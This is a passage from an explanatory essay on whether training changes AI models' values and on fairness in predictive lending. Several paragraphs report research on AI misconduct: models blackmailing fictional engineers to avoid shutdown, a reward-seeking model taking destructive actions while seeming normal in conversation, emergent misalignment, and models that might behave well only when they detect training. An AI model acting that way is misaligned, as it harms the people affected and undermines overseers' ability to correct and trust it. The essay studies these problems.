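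The next stage, training on people's preferences between answers, usually changed the models' positions much less. On abortion, support rose by 5 to 11 points, depending on the method, though on climate change one method raised it by 27. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets differed mostly in style and seldom in position. They wrote 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides, and training on these with one method moved the model a long way towards the preferred side. Another method, which strongly penalised the model for drifting from its starting point, left the model's views on immigration almost unchanged. Preference training can therefore change values if the data contrast them and the penalty is weak enough.

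A few contradictory examples can undo a great deal of earlier training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, the researchers trained it on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules. They then gave it 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and the cheapest choice agreed. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In a second version, 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, and the figure dropped to 13%.

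Early values lasted better when Minder and colleagues trained their finished models further on chemistry. Values weakened in every model, but they remained stronger in those trained on the comments from the start. The results may differ because the 164 examples directly contradicted the charter, whereas chemistry lessons don't contradict moral principles. The charter was also added after pretraining, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research in which further training quickly erased behaviour learned in fine-tuning but not behaviour learned in pretraining.

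Post-training can also have effects far beyond its examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that good documents in pretraining did not prevent it. The effects of training for good conduct can spread too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic situations. Its conduct improved on dozens of tests, including in fields outside the training, and the gains persisted when people pressured it to behave badly.

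Post-training can change a model's behaviour broadly without changing it in the way developers want. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models with human participants in psychology experiments. Post-training made the models' behaviour less like people's in every field tested, and the gap was wider in newer generations. This is evidence against the idea that post-training only makes models superficially more polite, but it doesn't show that the models acquired better values.

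### Training on written principles

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct behaviour seen in earlier tests, where models from several developers sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on scenarios similar to the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in very different situations that model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also tried training on stories about a well-behaved AI and documents about its constitution, the set of principles it has published for its Claude models. This reduced such misconduct by more than a factor of three.

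Training a model on documents that explain how it should behave may determine which values it learns when fine-tuning examples leave this open. An assistant that declines to lie could be following a principle of honesty or merely avoiding complaints, and the same examples would fit both. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents of this kind, then fine-tuned them identically. The models came to express different values.

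Results from other groups are less encouraging. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that such documents brought no clear improvement on more realistic tests, and that their effects tended to disappear when the company trained its models to reason. Baines and colleagues' own experiment used a charter with seven clauses, two of which appeared in the documents but not in the worked examples. The charter raised one model's compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53%, but another's only from 26% to 37%. Written principles help, but developers cannot assume that a model will apply a principle that no example has demonstrated.

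### Changed or merely hidden?

A model's disposition has changed if the model behaves differently wherever the disposition would matter. If the new behaviour appears only in the kinds of situation made familiar by training or testing, the disposition is merely hidden. Researchers met this problem several years before ChatGPT appeared, while working on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The vector for "nurse" was closer to "she" than to "he", so researchers adjusted the vectors to make such words equally close to both.

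Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that two methods for reducing gender bias in word vectors lowered the measured bias but left most of the underlying pattern in place. They took the 500 words with the strongest male associations and the 500 with the strongest female ones, and had a program sort the adjusted vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of words under one method and 85.6% under the other. For example, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and other words that had originally been associated with women.

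In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed language models texts in African American Language and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the people who had written them. When asked openly about Black people, the more recent models gave largely favourable descriptions, but they linked the dialect with negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In imaginary murder trials, the models sentenced speakers of the dialect to death 27.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for speakers of standard American English. Training on human feedback had reduced the open prejudice but had no clear effect on the covert kind.

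In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai and colleagues (2025) adapted the tests psychologists use to measure unconscious bias in people. They found widespread stereotyping in eight models that developers had trained to avoid it. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the figures are a poor guide to how much covert prejudice today's chatbots have.

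Newer models can still act differently while giving similar answers in conversation. After the 164 contradictory examples, the model in the crew experiment usually ignored the charter, yet it discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Baines and colleagues also cite an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026), in which a model trained to seek reward took destructive actions to get it but looked the same as an ordinary model in conversation.

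Asking a model about its values is therefore a weak test. A better test gives the model choices in which the old and new dispositions lead to different actions, then increases the disadvantages of the better action. When Baines and colleagues raised the price of the crew that the charter favoured, the model trained only on ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew, while the model trained with contradictory examples chose it less and less. Testers can also approach the subject indirectly, as Hofmann and colleagues did with dialect, or check whether the change survives further training on something unrelated.

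Examining a model's internal representations can reveal associations that do not appear in its answers, but an association found this way does not necessarily affect the model's decisions, which is what matters. A model has to represent a stereotype in order to recognise one, just as a person can know a slur without using it. Testers can look for an effect on decisions by changing only the dialect or name in a case and comparing the results.

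Passing every test does not rule out bad behaviour. If a model behaves well in all of 300 independent trials, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, or 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. This calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, which may be false if the model can detect tests. Tice and colleagues also mention that a model might detect that it is in training and behave well only to protect its existing preferences.

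### What unlearning can remove

Unlearning means making a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. The only sure way to do this is to retrain the model from the start without that data. Approximate methods instead adjust the existing model, for example by lowering the probability of the unwanted text while training the model to keep its other abilities. They can stop a model from reproducing a particular passage or answering questions about a particular subject. But knowledge that seemed to be gone has often returned after further training, which suggests that these methods made it harder to retrieve but did not erase it. A model may also infer a deleted fact from related facts that remain.

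Removing text before training works better for specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out documents on biology that could help someone cause harm. The resulting models knew little about the subject, even after further training on it with up to 300 million tokens, and performed as well as others on general tests. But developers must decide what to remove before they see the finished model. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a compromise from July 2026, in which pretraining confines such knowledge to particular modules that developers can later switch on or off.

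Values are harder to remove than facts about a specialised subject because no identifiable set of documents contains them. A prejudice about dialect may come from millions of pages, most of which would be harmless on their own. To remove most discussion of AI, Tice and colleagues had to discard over 9% of their pretraining data, and this reduced misaligned choices much less than adding good examples did. Deleting every hostile remark about a group might also leave a model unable to recognise hostility. Text filters already remove much of what members of such groups have written. Teaching a model better values currently looks more promising than making it unlearn bad ones.

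### Chang's case against later guardrails

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that developers cannot fix AI in this way, because the trouble lies in its basic design. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, summarises a talk she gave in February 2025, in which she described regulation and methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback as "ad hoc guardrails". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

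1. An aligned system must match human values, which are not the same as people's preferences.
2. Developers build systems to pursue non-evaluative proxies, meaning things one can describe without judging their worth. A hiring program may look for CVs like those of current staff instead of for the best candidate.
3. No such proxy matches a value across a wide range of circumstances.
4. Developers also assume that if two options can be compared, either one is better or they are equally good. In hard choices, neither is true.
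5. Guardrails added later leave these mistakes in place.
6. Guardrails therefore cannot produce alignment.

Chang is right to separate values from preferences, since people can prefer flattery to honest advice. But developers who follow her advice would still have to decide which values count, and whose considered judgements to use when people disagree. Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, asked in response to an earlier column of hers what these human values are, and found no clear answer.

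Also, current systems probably do not all rely on non-evaluative proxies. That description fits a program that matches CVs, but it fits less well when a rater marks an answer as cruel or a model learns from a document explaining why honesty matters, because the rating and the document both express value judgements. Chang could reply that the computer receives only a number or a string of words. But so would the "value-based" AI she proposes, because it would process facts about values, and people would have to record those facts in some form.

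Chang's claim that proxies fail across a wide range of circumstances is plausible for any single, fixed proxy. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness is a good example. But developers can limit where they use a system and replace a proxy when they discover it fails. To rule out alignment, she would need to show that no series of corrections could make a system good enough for its purpose, which is a much stronger claim.

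The point about hard choices is more original. In an interview with a student newspaper, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she uses the example of choosing between a chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream. Suppose that neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better pudding would have to beat the ice cream, and often it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par". A system that gives every option a single score *u* cannot represent this, because

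> if *u*(pudding) = *u*(ice cream) and *u*(better pudding) > *u*(pudding), then *u*(better pudding) > *u*(ice cream)

Other philosophers explain such cases by uncertainty, or by vagueness in words like "better". Chang answers in *Human in the Loop!* that uncertainty or vagueness would make it permissible to flip a coin, whereas in a hard choice the options themselves never justify doing so. She thinks that people settle hard choices by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to choose it, and that a machine cannot do this for them.

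Even if all of this is true, present designs may still be defensible. Training uses a single score, but that score applies to the system's answers, so developers can reward the system for answering that neither career is better and leaving the decision to the user. A program can also compare options under many weightings of what matters and refer the decision to a person when the weightings favour different options.

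Cherwell's interviewer suggested that any misalignment would then be limited to hard cases. Chang replied by comparing AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career and spouse. Each choice might be reasonable, but the child would lose the chance to shape their own life. This is a good objection to letting machines make such decisions, but it has less force against a system that only sets out the options.

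The claim about guardrails is the weakest part of the argument. Post-training changes the same parameters that pretraining set, so it does more than put guardrails around a finished model. Chang told Cherwell that models need a "fundamental rewiring", but her remedy is to teach them to recognise hard choices and present them to people. Her premises do not show that post-training could not teach this. The argument is more persuasive against developers who train a model to win raters' approval and then use approval to test it. More such training would not reveal where approval and value differ. OpenAI's trial users, for example, liked the flattering GPT-4o update.

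## How can a fault in the data be told from an injustice in the world?

When a lender's model rates one group of applicants as riskier than another, the records may be wrong about that group, or they may be right about people whom society has treated badly. A data fault is a defect in sampling, measurement or labelling that makes the data misdescribe the world. An existing injustice is an unjust condition that the data record accurately. Anyone who wants to correct the model needs to know which one they face, because better data will not remove an injustice.

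Older classifications of bias do not separate faults in the data from injustices in the world. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Pre-existing bias "has its roots in social institutions, practices and attitudes", technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias appears when people use the system. Pre-existing bias covers both the false marks of a teacher who marks girls down out of prejudice and accurate wage records from a labour market that underpays women.

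Danks and London classify bias by its source. It can come from the training data, from the information an algorithm uses or ignores, or from the way it processes that information. It can also come from use in the wrong setting, as when someone takes a self-driving car trained on American roads to Britain, or from people misreading the output. This classification helps an engineer decide where to intervene, but it doesn't separate the false marks from the true wages, since both would count as bias from training data.

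Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness: Choices, Assumptions, and Definitions*, do separate them. They distinguish the world as it should and could be, the world as it is, and the world according to the data. Societal bias lies between the ideal and the real world, and statistical bias between the real world and the data. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman similarly distinguishes inaccurate or unrepresentative data from accurate data about an unjust world. A recorded gap between two groups can then have three parts:

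> recorded gap = gap in a just world + gap due to injustice + gap due to faulty data

The data show only the total.

### One set of records, two worlds

Suppose a lender buys records from a credit bureau, a company that collects reports of people's payments from many firms. The records show a default rate of 10% in group A and 20% in group B. Two different situations could have produced these records.

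| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defaults on record | 100 | 200 |
| World 1: actual defaults | 100 | 100 |
| World 2: actual defaults | 100 | 200 |

In World 1 the groups are equally reliable. Many people in B pay in cash at shops whose reports reach the bureau late, so 100 borrowers who paid on time appear as defaulters. In World 2 the records are correct. Employers and property owners shut B out for decades, and many of its members have no savings to cover the loss of a week's wages.

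If defaulters repay nothing, a lender that wants to break even must charge interest of *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share who default. That comes to 11.1% for a default rate of 10%, and 25% for a rate of 20%. In World 1 a lender that trusts the records charges B 25% when 11.1% would cover its losses. Halving B's predicted default rate makes the prediction true and the price right. (Finding the 100 misrecorded people would be better still, since halving the rate for everyone also helps the real defaulters.)

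In World 2, halving the predicted default rate replaces an accurate prediction with one that is too low. The lender charges B 11.1% interest and loses an average of $111 on every $1,000 it lends, and 200 people still default. A lender might choose to bear that loss for the sake of fairness, but that would be a subsidy, and calling it a correction of the data would hide the cost. Preventing the defaults would require changes to borrowers' work, savings or property.

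### Evidence from outside the records

More records from the same bureau cannot show which of the two worlds the lender is in, just as more police records could not settle how much crime there was in the two districts discussed earlier. The lender needs a measurement that would not have the same fault. It could pick 100 recorded defaulters in B at random and ask them for receipts. In World 1 about half of them, usually between 40 and 60, would have paid on time, while in World 2 hardly any would have. Some people who paid will have lost their receipts, so the check may understate the fault. The lender should also check some people in A and some with clean records, because mistakes can go in either direction.

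Another approach is to audit the recording process. Investigators could make identical payments on the same day, some online and some in cash, and see when each reaches the bureau. This would reveal the cause of the fault only if that cause is still operating, and it would not show how many old records are wrong. Researchers can audit exams too. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college entrance test, work differently for African American candidates. Such studies typically compare people with similar overall scores and look for questions that one group gets wrong more often than another. They can find a skewed question but may miss the problem when every question is equally skewed.

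Statistics can sometimes help to tell a fault in the data from an injustice in the world, if people accept assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, treat each recorded decision as a possibly mistaken measurement of the decision a person deserved. They assume that people with the same relevant characteristics deserve the same decision whatever their group. They also assume that officials sometimes refuse deserving people from the disadvantaged group and approve undeserving people from the advantaged one, but never the reverse. Finally, they need a characteristic that helps to show who deserves approval but does not affect how likely officials are to be unfair.

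An invented example, in which that characteristic is a long time in the same job, shows how this can work.

| Share approved | Short time in job | Long time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | 40% | 64% |
| Advantaged group | 60% | 84% |

Let *u* be the share of deserving applicants whom officials refuse in the disadvantaged group, and *v* the share of undeserving applicants whom they approve in the advantaged group. Dividing the disadvantaged group's approvals by 1 − *u* gives the share who deserve a loan. Dividing the advantaged group's refusals by 1 − *v* gives the share who do not. The two shares must add up to one, both for short and for long employment:

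> 0.40/(1 − *u*) + 0.40/(1 − *v*) = 1
>
> 0.64/(1 − *u*) + 0.16/(1 − *v*) = 1

The only solution is *u* = *v* = 0.2, so 50% of applicants with a short time in the job and 80% of those with a long time in the job deserved a loan.

Zhang and colleagues also provide ways to test how much the answer changes if the assumptions fail. But in their lending example, the relevant characteristics include income, debts and overdue payments. The method can detect unfair decisions by loan officers, but if past injustice lowered someone's income, it treats a refusal based on that income as deserved.

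Researchers need a causal study to find out where a real difference comes from. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit bureau records to census data, covering over 25 million people according to an earlier version of the study (Hendren, Bakker and colleagues, 2025). Credit scores already differed greatly by race, class and hometown at age 25, mainly because of missed payments. This seems to fit World 2, but the finding alone cannot rule out faulty recording, because the data on missed payments also come from the bureau's records.

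From data on people who moved, Bakker and colleagues estimate that childhood exposure to a place accounts for about half of the differences in missed payments between hometowns. This result is more telling, because errors in recording bills would hardly depend on where the adults grew up. Income and observed wealth, by contrast, explain at most 10% to 35% of the gaps between groups. Nathaniel Hendren, one of the researchers, told the Minneapolis Fed that the team thinks adult credit differences "have their roots in childhood" (*Why do some people pay loans on time?*). However, the estimate concerns places and does not directly explain the gap between races.

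Even a complete causal account would not establish that a difference is unjust, because someone still has to supply a moral standard and judge the causes by it. Group B might default more often simply because its members are younger. Danks and London cite speech and language pathology, in which 97% of American workers were women. The figure is accurate, but they suggest that, given the history of the workplace, such imbalances are more likely to reflect discrimination when they disadvantage women.

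### When "bias in, bias out" fails

Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on the decisions of prejudiced people can show the opposite prejudice, contrary to the common saying "bias in, bias out". A lender therefore cannot reliably infer a model's bias from the known prejudice of the people whose decisions it was trained on.

Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians have identical files. In each group, 20 people behave nervously and 10 of them carry contraband, while 80 behave normally and 4 of them carry contraband. Police notice the behaviour but do not record it. They search every Black pedestrian but only the nervous white pedestrians. Developers could train a model on the resulting records in three ways.

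| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Score for white people | Score for Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband | Only people searched | 50% | 14% |
| Whether an officer searches | Everyone | 20% | 100% |
| Whether police find contraband, counting unsearched people as having none | Everyone | 10% | 14% |

The true rate is 14% in both groups. A model trained only on the searches rates white people as far riskier, because prejudice led to searches of many innocent Black people, which lowered the rate recorded for Black people. The other two models reproduce the prejudice.

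Rambachan and Roth identify three conditions that together produce the reversal. Outcomes are known only for the people the decision-maker selected, the decision-maker holds one group to a different standard, and the decisions draw on information missing from the data. The reversal can also happen when prejudice keeps people out of the data. If a manager hires Black applicants only if they are exceptional, a model trained on employees' performance will overrate Black applicants in general.

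The researchers illustrated this with New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which include over 350,000 searches. They hid the officers' stated reasons from the model and discarded some searches to imitate different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice against Black people grew, the model placed fewer of them in the riskier half when it predicted contraband from the searches alone, but more when it used either of the other two targets.

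Rambachan and Roth's proof compares more prejudice with less, and does not show that the resulting treatment is fair. It also assumes that officers recorded contraband honestly, without planting or ignoring evidence. Kallus and Zhou found that unfairness can persist against the group that earlier decisions harmed, but they studied models adjusted to look fair on the selected records, whereas Rambachan and Roth assume no adjustment.

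Knowing that decision-makers were prejudiced therefore does not show which way the data are wrong. The direction of the error depends on whether the prejudice affected who is in the data or what was recorded about them. If earlier lenders had only been stricter with group B, its accepted borrowers should, other things being equal, have defaulted less often than A's, so strictness would not explain B's recorded default rate of 20%.

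### Fairness methods that assume the answer

Builders without outside evidence often turn to a standard fairness method, but the choice of method already assumes something about the world. Friedler and colleagues distinguish the qualities on which a decision ought to depend, such as ability to repay, from what the file contains. They call these the construct space and the observed space, and describe two assumptions that people make about them. "What you see is what you get" means that recorded differences match real ones:

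> |real difference between two people − recorded difference| ≤ ε, for every pair of people

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. "We're all equal" means that the real qualities have almost the same distribution in every group. In World 1 the groups are equal and the records mislead, while in World 2 the records are right and the groups differ.

If applicants' files are accurate (World 2), a lender can be fair by treating people with similar files similarly. Strictly, this works only for graded decisions such as interest rates, because a yes-or-no cutoff will sometimes separate two nearly identical applicants. If the groups are equal underneath and the files are wrong (World 1), the lender can avoid discrimination by giving the groups similar outcomes overall. Each method goes wrong in the other world. Treating similar files alike in World 1 carries the bureau's errors into the loans. Equal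 approval rates in World 2 would mean turning down some people in A who are more likely to repay than people the lender accepts in B.

The same assumption can enter through the loss function. *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024) points out that adding a penalty for unfairness is like adopting a prior (a belief held before seeing the data) in favour of the decisions a fair world would produce. An engineer who increases the penalty to get a more equal result is in effect becoming more confident about a question that perhaps nobody has investigated.

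*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes that when records show a gap between groups, the assumption that the records are accurate contradicts the assumption that the groups are equal. But both assumptions can be false. Suppose the true default rates are 10% in group A and 16% in group B, and a credit bureau's errors raise B's recorded rate to 20%. Trusting the records makes the prediction for B four percentage points too high, while assuming that B has the same 10% rate as A makes it six points too low.

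Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", on which the groups may differ but decision-makers should treat them as if they did not, because the difference arose from circumstances outside people's control. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same. This makes sense for a theorem, but it hides the difference between a fault in the data and an existing injustice. Repayment records could refute the factual claim that the groups are equal, but not the moral claim that a lender should treat them as equal, though the records would show how much money the lender should expect to lose by doing so.

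Some constructs are easier to learn about than others. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), which criticises this framework, describes its construct spaces as unknowable. That seems right for innate potential, which a college might want to reward but cannot observe. It is too pessimistic for a construct such as whether someone paid a bill, which can be checked.

### Arrest records and medical bills

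In the earlier example of two police districts, either conduct or policing differed, but both can differ at once. Suppose that members of one group offend one and a half times as often as members of another, and that offenders in the first group are twice as likely to be arrested as offenders in the second. Leaving wrongful arrests aside, the first group's arrest rate will be three times as high. Perfect records of crime would reduce the ratio from 3 to 1.5, which is the real difference in offending.

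Some scholars object to using arrests to predict reoffending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial remedy in which only arrests for violent crime are counted, because people think these figures are less biased. This leaves fewer cases to learn from and covers fewer of the offences a court may care about. Mitchell and colleagues add that even a perfect measure of crime would reflect unequal social structures, and that societal bias affects what the law defines as a crime.

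Whether an arrest record is faulty also depends on its use. A jail predicting next year's arrivals can use arrest figures as they stand, because they are accurate for that purpose. Any unjust policing behind them is then an injustice in the world rather than a fault in the data. If a judge treats the same figures as a measure of crime, the unequal policing becomes a source of measurement error. Similarly, in the hospital study, unequal access to care helped make accurate medical bills a poor measure of illness. Choosing a better target did not by itself give anyone better access to a doctor.

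A builder might turn any injustice into a measurement error by choosing an ideal enough construct (the quality the data are meant to measure), which could threaten the distinction between the two. For example, an exam score can accurately measure what an applicant knows at eighteen but be a poor measure of what the same person would have known after attending better schools. A college may have good reason to care about what the applicant would have known. But the better schooling never happened, so no audit can recover the score it would have produced, and the student will still arrive without the knowledge. People can keep the distinction if they choose the construct before asking whether the data are faulty, and say whether it describes the actual world or an imagined one.

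People also sometimes remove accurate facts from records because of a moral judgement about how long a person's past should count. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. Mitchell and colleagues also mention a risk assessment tool for courts that no longer counts missed court dates after a certain period. Some of the removed facts may still have helped to predict behaviour.

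### Do the two classes overlap?

One objection to the distinction is that injustice causes many data faults. Heavy policing of a poor district can be unjust and can also make its arrest figures exaggerate its share of crime. Data faults can also cause injustice. Fazelpour and Danks point out that biased assessments can create inequalities where there were none. If teachers underrate some students who perform as well as their classmates, and a university relies on the marks, those students will lose opportunities and may actually fall behind.

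Faults in the data and injustices in the world need different remedies, although the objection is right about their causes. Suppose perfect records replaced the existing ones. Any part of the gap that disappeared would be a data fault, even if injustice had caused it. The rest would be a real difference, and if it was unjust, only a change in people's circumstances could put it right. In the arrest example, unequal policing deserves attention for its own sake, but a court could make its predictions more accurate without waiting for police reform if it found a better measure of crime.

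The remedies for faulty data and for injustice can still overlap, as credit records show. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) reports that widely used American credit scores predict default less well for minority and low-income consumers. On a standard measure of how well a score ranks defaulters above other borrowers, the gap is 7% to 9%. Advanced machine learning models showed the same pattern, which came almost entirely from the credit reports. The paper warns of a cycle in which poor data restrict access to credit, which leads to more poor data. Better scoring may not be enough to break the cycle, and some groups may need more opportunities to build a credit record.

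A gap in a person's credit record is a data fault, since perfect information would remove it, but some gaps can't be filled from existing records. If a person has never had a loan, there is no repayment record to correct, and someone would have to lend to them first. Other gaps are easier to fill. Mitchell and colleagues note that immigrant communities have historically made more use of informal loans, which banks' records omit. Those repayments took place, so a lender could ask for evidence of them.

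## Is it wrong to predict an unjust world accurately?

Suppose a lender has corrected any faults in its records, chosen a sensible target and tested its model thoroughly. The model accurately predicts that applicants from a group made poorer by past discrimination would default more often, so the lender refuses a larger share of them. The past discrimination was clearly wrong, but it is less clear whether the lender wrongs these applicants now.

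### The argument from compounding injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, describes an applicant called Darnell. Employers who see his Black-sounding name are less likely to interview him, and those who do interview him undervalue his qualifications. He therefore earns less than he would have otherwise, and a lender refuses him a loan for a house because of his income. Hellman's argument runs as follows:

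1. Employers wronged Darnell by discriminating against him.
2. That wrong explains his low income, the trait on which the lender relies.
3. By refusing him because of his income, the lender carries the harm of the discrimination forward, from his job to his housing.
4. If an action carries the harm of a wrong forward in this way, that is a moral reason against it, though other reasons may outweigh it.
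5. The lender therefore has a reason not to refuse Darnell, even if its prediction is accurate.

A more accurate model would not remove this reason, and choosing other features might not either. If the lender replaced income with credit history, health and marital status, each could reflect the same discrimination, because low-paid men are less likely to marry and the stress of discrimination damages health. Hellman hopes machine learning might find predictors less affected by past injustice, but expects this to happen only if builders design the algorithm to look for them.

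The fourth premise is modest. People who suffered abuse may be more likely to become abusive, and leaving an abusive partner who was himself abused would add to the harm he has already suffered. Hellman thinks this is a reason against leaving, but not one strong enough to require anyone to stay.

A hypothetical calculation shows how little the reason to avoid compounding injustice might change lending decisions. As in the credit bureau example, a lender that charges 25% interest breaks even at a 20% risk of default. On a $1,000 loan, each further percentage point of risk costs it $12.50 on average. If it is willing to lose up to $20 per loan for this reason, it can accept applicants with a risk of up to 21.6%. That would include an applicant with a 21% risk, but not one with a 30% risk. Hellman accepts that the principle may make a difference only in marginal cases.

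Hellman thinks it has more force in life insurance. Women who have suffered domestic abuse are more likely to die during the term of a policy, so an accurate insurer would charge them more, adding a financial penalty to the abuse. An insurer could charge them the ordinary rate and spread the cost over all its customers, but it might then lose business to competitors that did not. She therefore suggests that a law may be necessary and cites a 2015 count of 42 American states that had banned at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

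### Doubts about the premises

A lender rarely knows why a particular applicant is poor. Darnell might have earned the same without any discrimination, and another applicant might be poor because a former employer cheated her. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason is stronger the more likely it is that injustice caused the trait. This is sensible, but the lender's best evidence that someone has suffered racial discrimination will often be that person's race. It would then have to judge individuals by a generalisation about their group, which critics of these models often object to.

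It is also unclear why the cause of someone's poverty should matter. If two applicants are equally poor, one because of discrimination and the other because of a flood, Hellman's principle gives the lender an extra reason to help the first. She is open to the idea that people should avoid compounding misfortune too, but she is more confident about injustice. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a duty not to cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off better explains our intuitions. That duty would count just as much against refusing Darnell because the house he wants is on unstable ground as against refusing him for a reason connected to the discrimination.

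Another objection is that the lender did nothing wrong, since it would refuse anybody with Darnell's income, however they came to have it. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, develops this objection by altering one of Hellman's examples, in which a state uses a history of childhood abuse to predict which prisoners will reoffend. Suppose the state instead gives prisoners a personality test that measures how prone they are to violence, and one man fails it because he was abused as a child. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks its use is objectionable only if the state fails to give the man what it owes anyone who is equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous.

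Eidelson argues that the insurance case troubles us partly because an insurer that treats abuse as one more pricing variable seems to accept the abuse. To show that what an action expresses can matter separately from whether it compounds an injustice, Eidelson imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice but loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates. The decision seems wrong in much the same way, although it compounds no injustice done to this person.

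Hellman answers that institutions choose their criteria knowing what society is like. An employer who turns away someone with poor skills is less responsible for the harm than the state that gave that person a bad school, but still bears some responsibility for making it worse. Eidelson quotes a later reply in which Hellman suggests that their intuitions may "lead in different directions". Hellman's conclusion does not require the lender to have done wrong, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. People can have a reason against an action that is permissible overall, and someone who ignores that reason may have overlooked something that mattered.

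The third premise also assumes that a refusal harms the applicant, but Eidelson points out that a loan can leave a borrower worse off through foreclosure or bankruptcy. Suppose that a repaid loan improves a borrower's life by 10 units and a default worsens it by 50. At a 10% risk of default, the loan is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 units to the borrower on average. At a 20% risk it is worth 8 − 10 = −2 units, so a refusal leaves applicants better off on average, although 80 in every 100 would have repaid and benefited. The objection depends on the terms of the loan, and it is much weaker in the insurer's case, because paying a higher premium for the same policy does not benefit the customer.

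### Inequality that follows race or sex

Eidelson agrees with Hellman that accurate selection can be objectionable but gives a different reason, which is patterned inequality. Inequality is patterned when the worse off belong disproportionately to a socially recognised group, such as a race or sex. Eidelson argues that this does more harm than the same amount of inequality spread at random. Once race predicts education or income, employers have an incentive to use it as a shortcut. Members of the disadvantaged group, expecting rejection, have less reason to acquire skills, and their lower skills then seem to justify the shortcut. People also tend to live near and know others of their own race, so one person's failure reduces the contacts and help available to the rest of the group. If a group is stigmatised, the public may treat its poverty as normal or respond with punishment instead of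 sympathy.

Accurate predictions, even perfect ones, sustain the pattern by giving more opportunities to people who already have more. Eidelson notes that imperfect prediction usually makes matters worse. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people in group A would repay a loan, and 800 of 1,000 in group B. A lender that could see the future would give 47% of its loans to group B. A real lender has to rely on signs such as savings. If 80% of the people in A who would repay have savings, but only 50% of those in B do, lending only to those who would repay and have savings means 720 loans in A and 400 in B, and B's share falls to 36%.

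Hellman and Eidelson would both object in many cases, including Darnell's, but their views differ on a minimum height for prison guards, which the US Supreme Court considered in 1977. Such a rule excludes far more women than men. Women are not shorter because anyone wronged them, so rejecting a short woman does not compound an injustice in Hellman's sense. Eidelson can still object, because the rule helps to keep women out of a traditionally male occupation. Hellman's objection applies and Eidelson's does not when a lender refuses a white man because he is poor, and he is poor because his employer stole his pension. The refusal compounds an injustice but does not reinforce a pattern of race or sex.

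History matters to Hellman's view, whereas Eidelson would find racial inequality just as urgent if it had arisen innocently. On Eidelson's view, the lender doesn't have to trace anyone's poverty to a wrong, but the objection to strict lending criteria depends on a forecast of what looser lending would do. If it led to so many foreclosures that the disadvantaged group ended up poorer, the strict criteria would be preferable on Eidelson's view, even though they produced a larger racial gap in lending.

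Eidelson's view does less to explain why Darnell himself has a complaint. It would favour lending to him because his success would improve the pattern, not because of anything the lender owes him in particular. Eidelson accepts this, and notes that other people may be as badly off and receive no similar help. The two views are compatible, because a lender could have one reason that concerns Darnell and another that concerns society. Hellman's view fits better with the idea that the lender owes Darnell an explanation, while Eidelson's is easier to apply to a policy covering thousands of applicants.

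### If the score is accurate, what is unfair about it?

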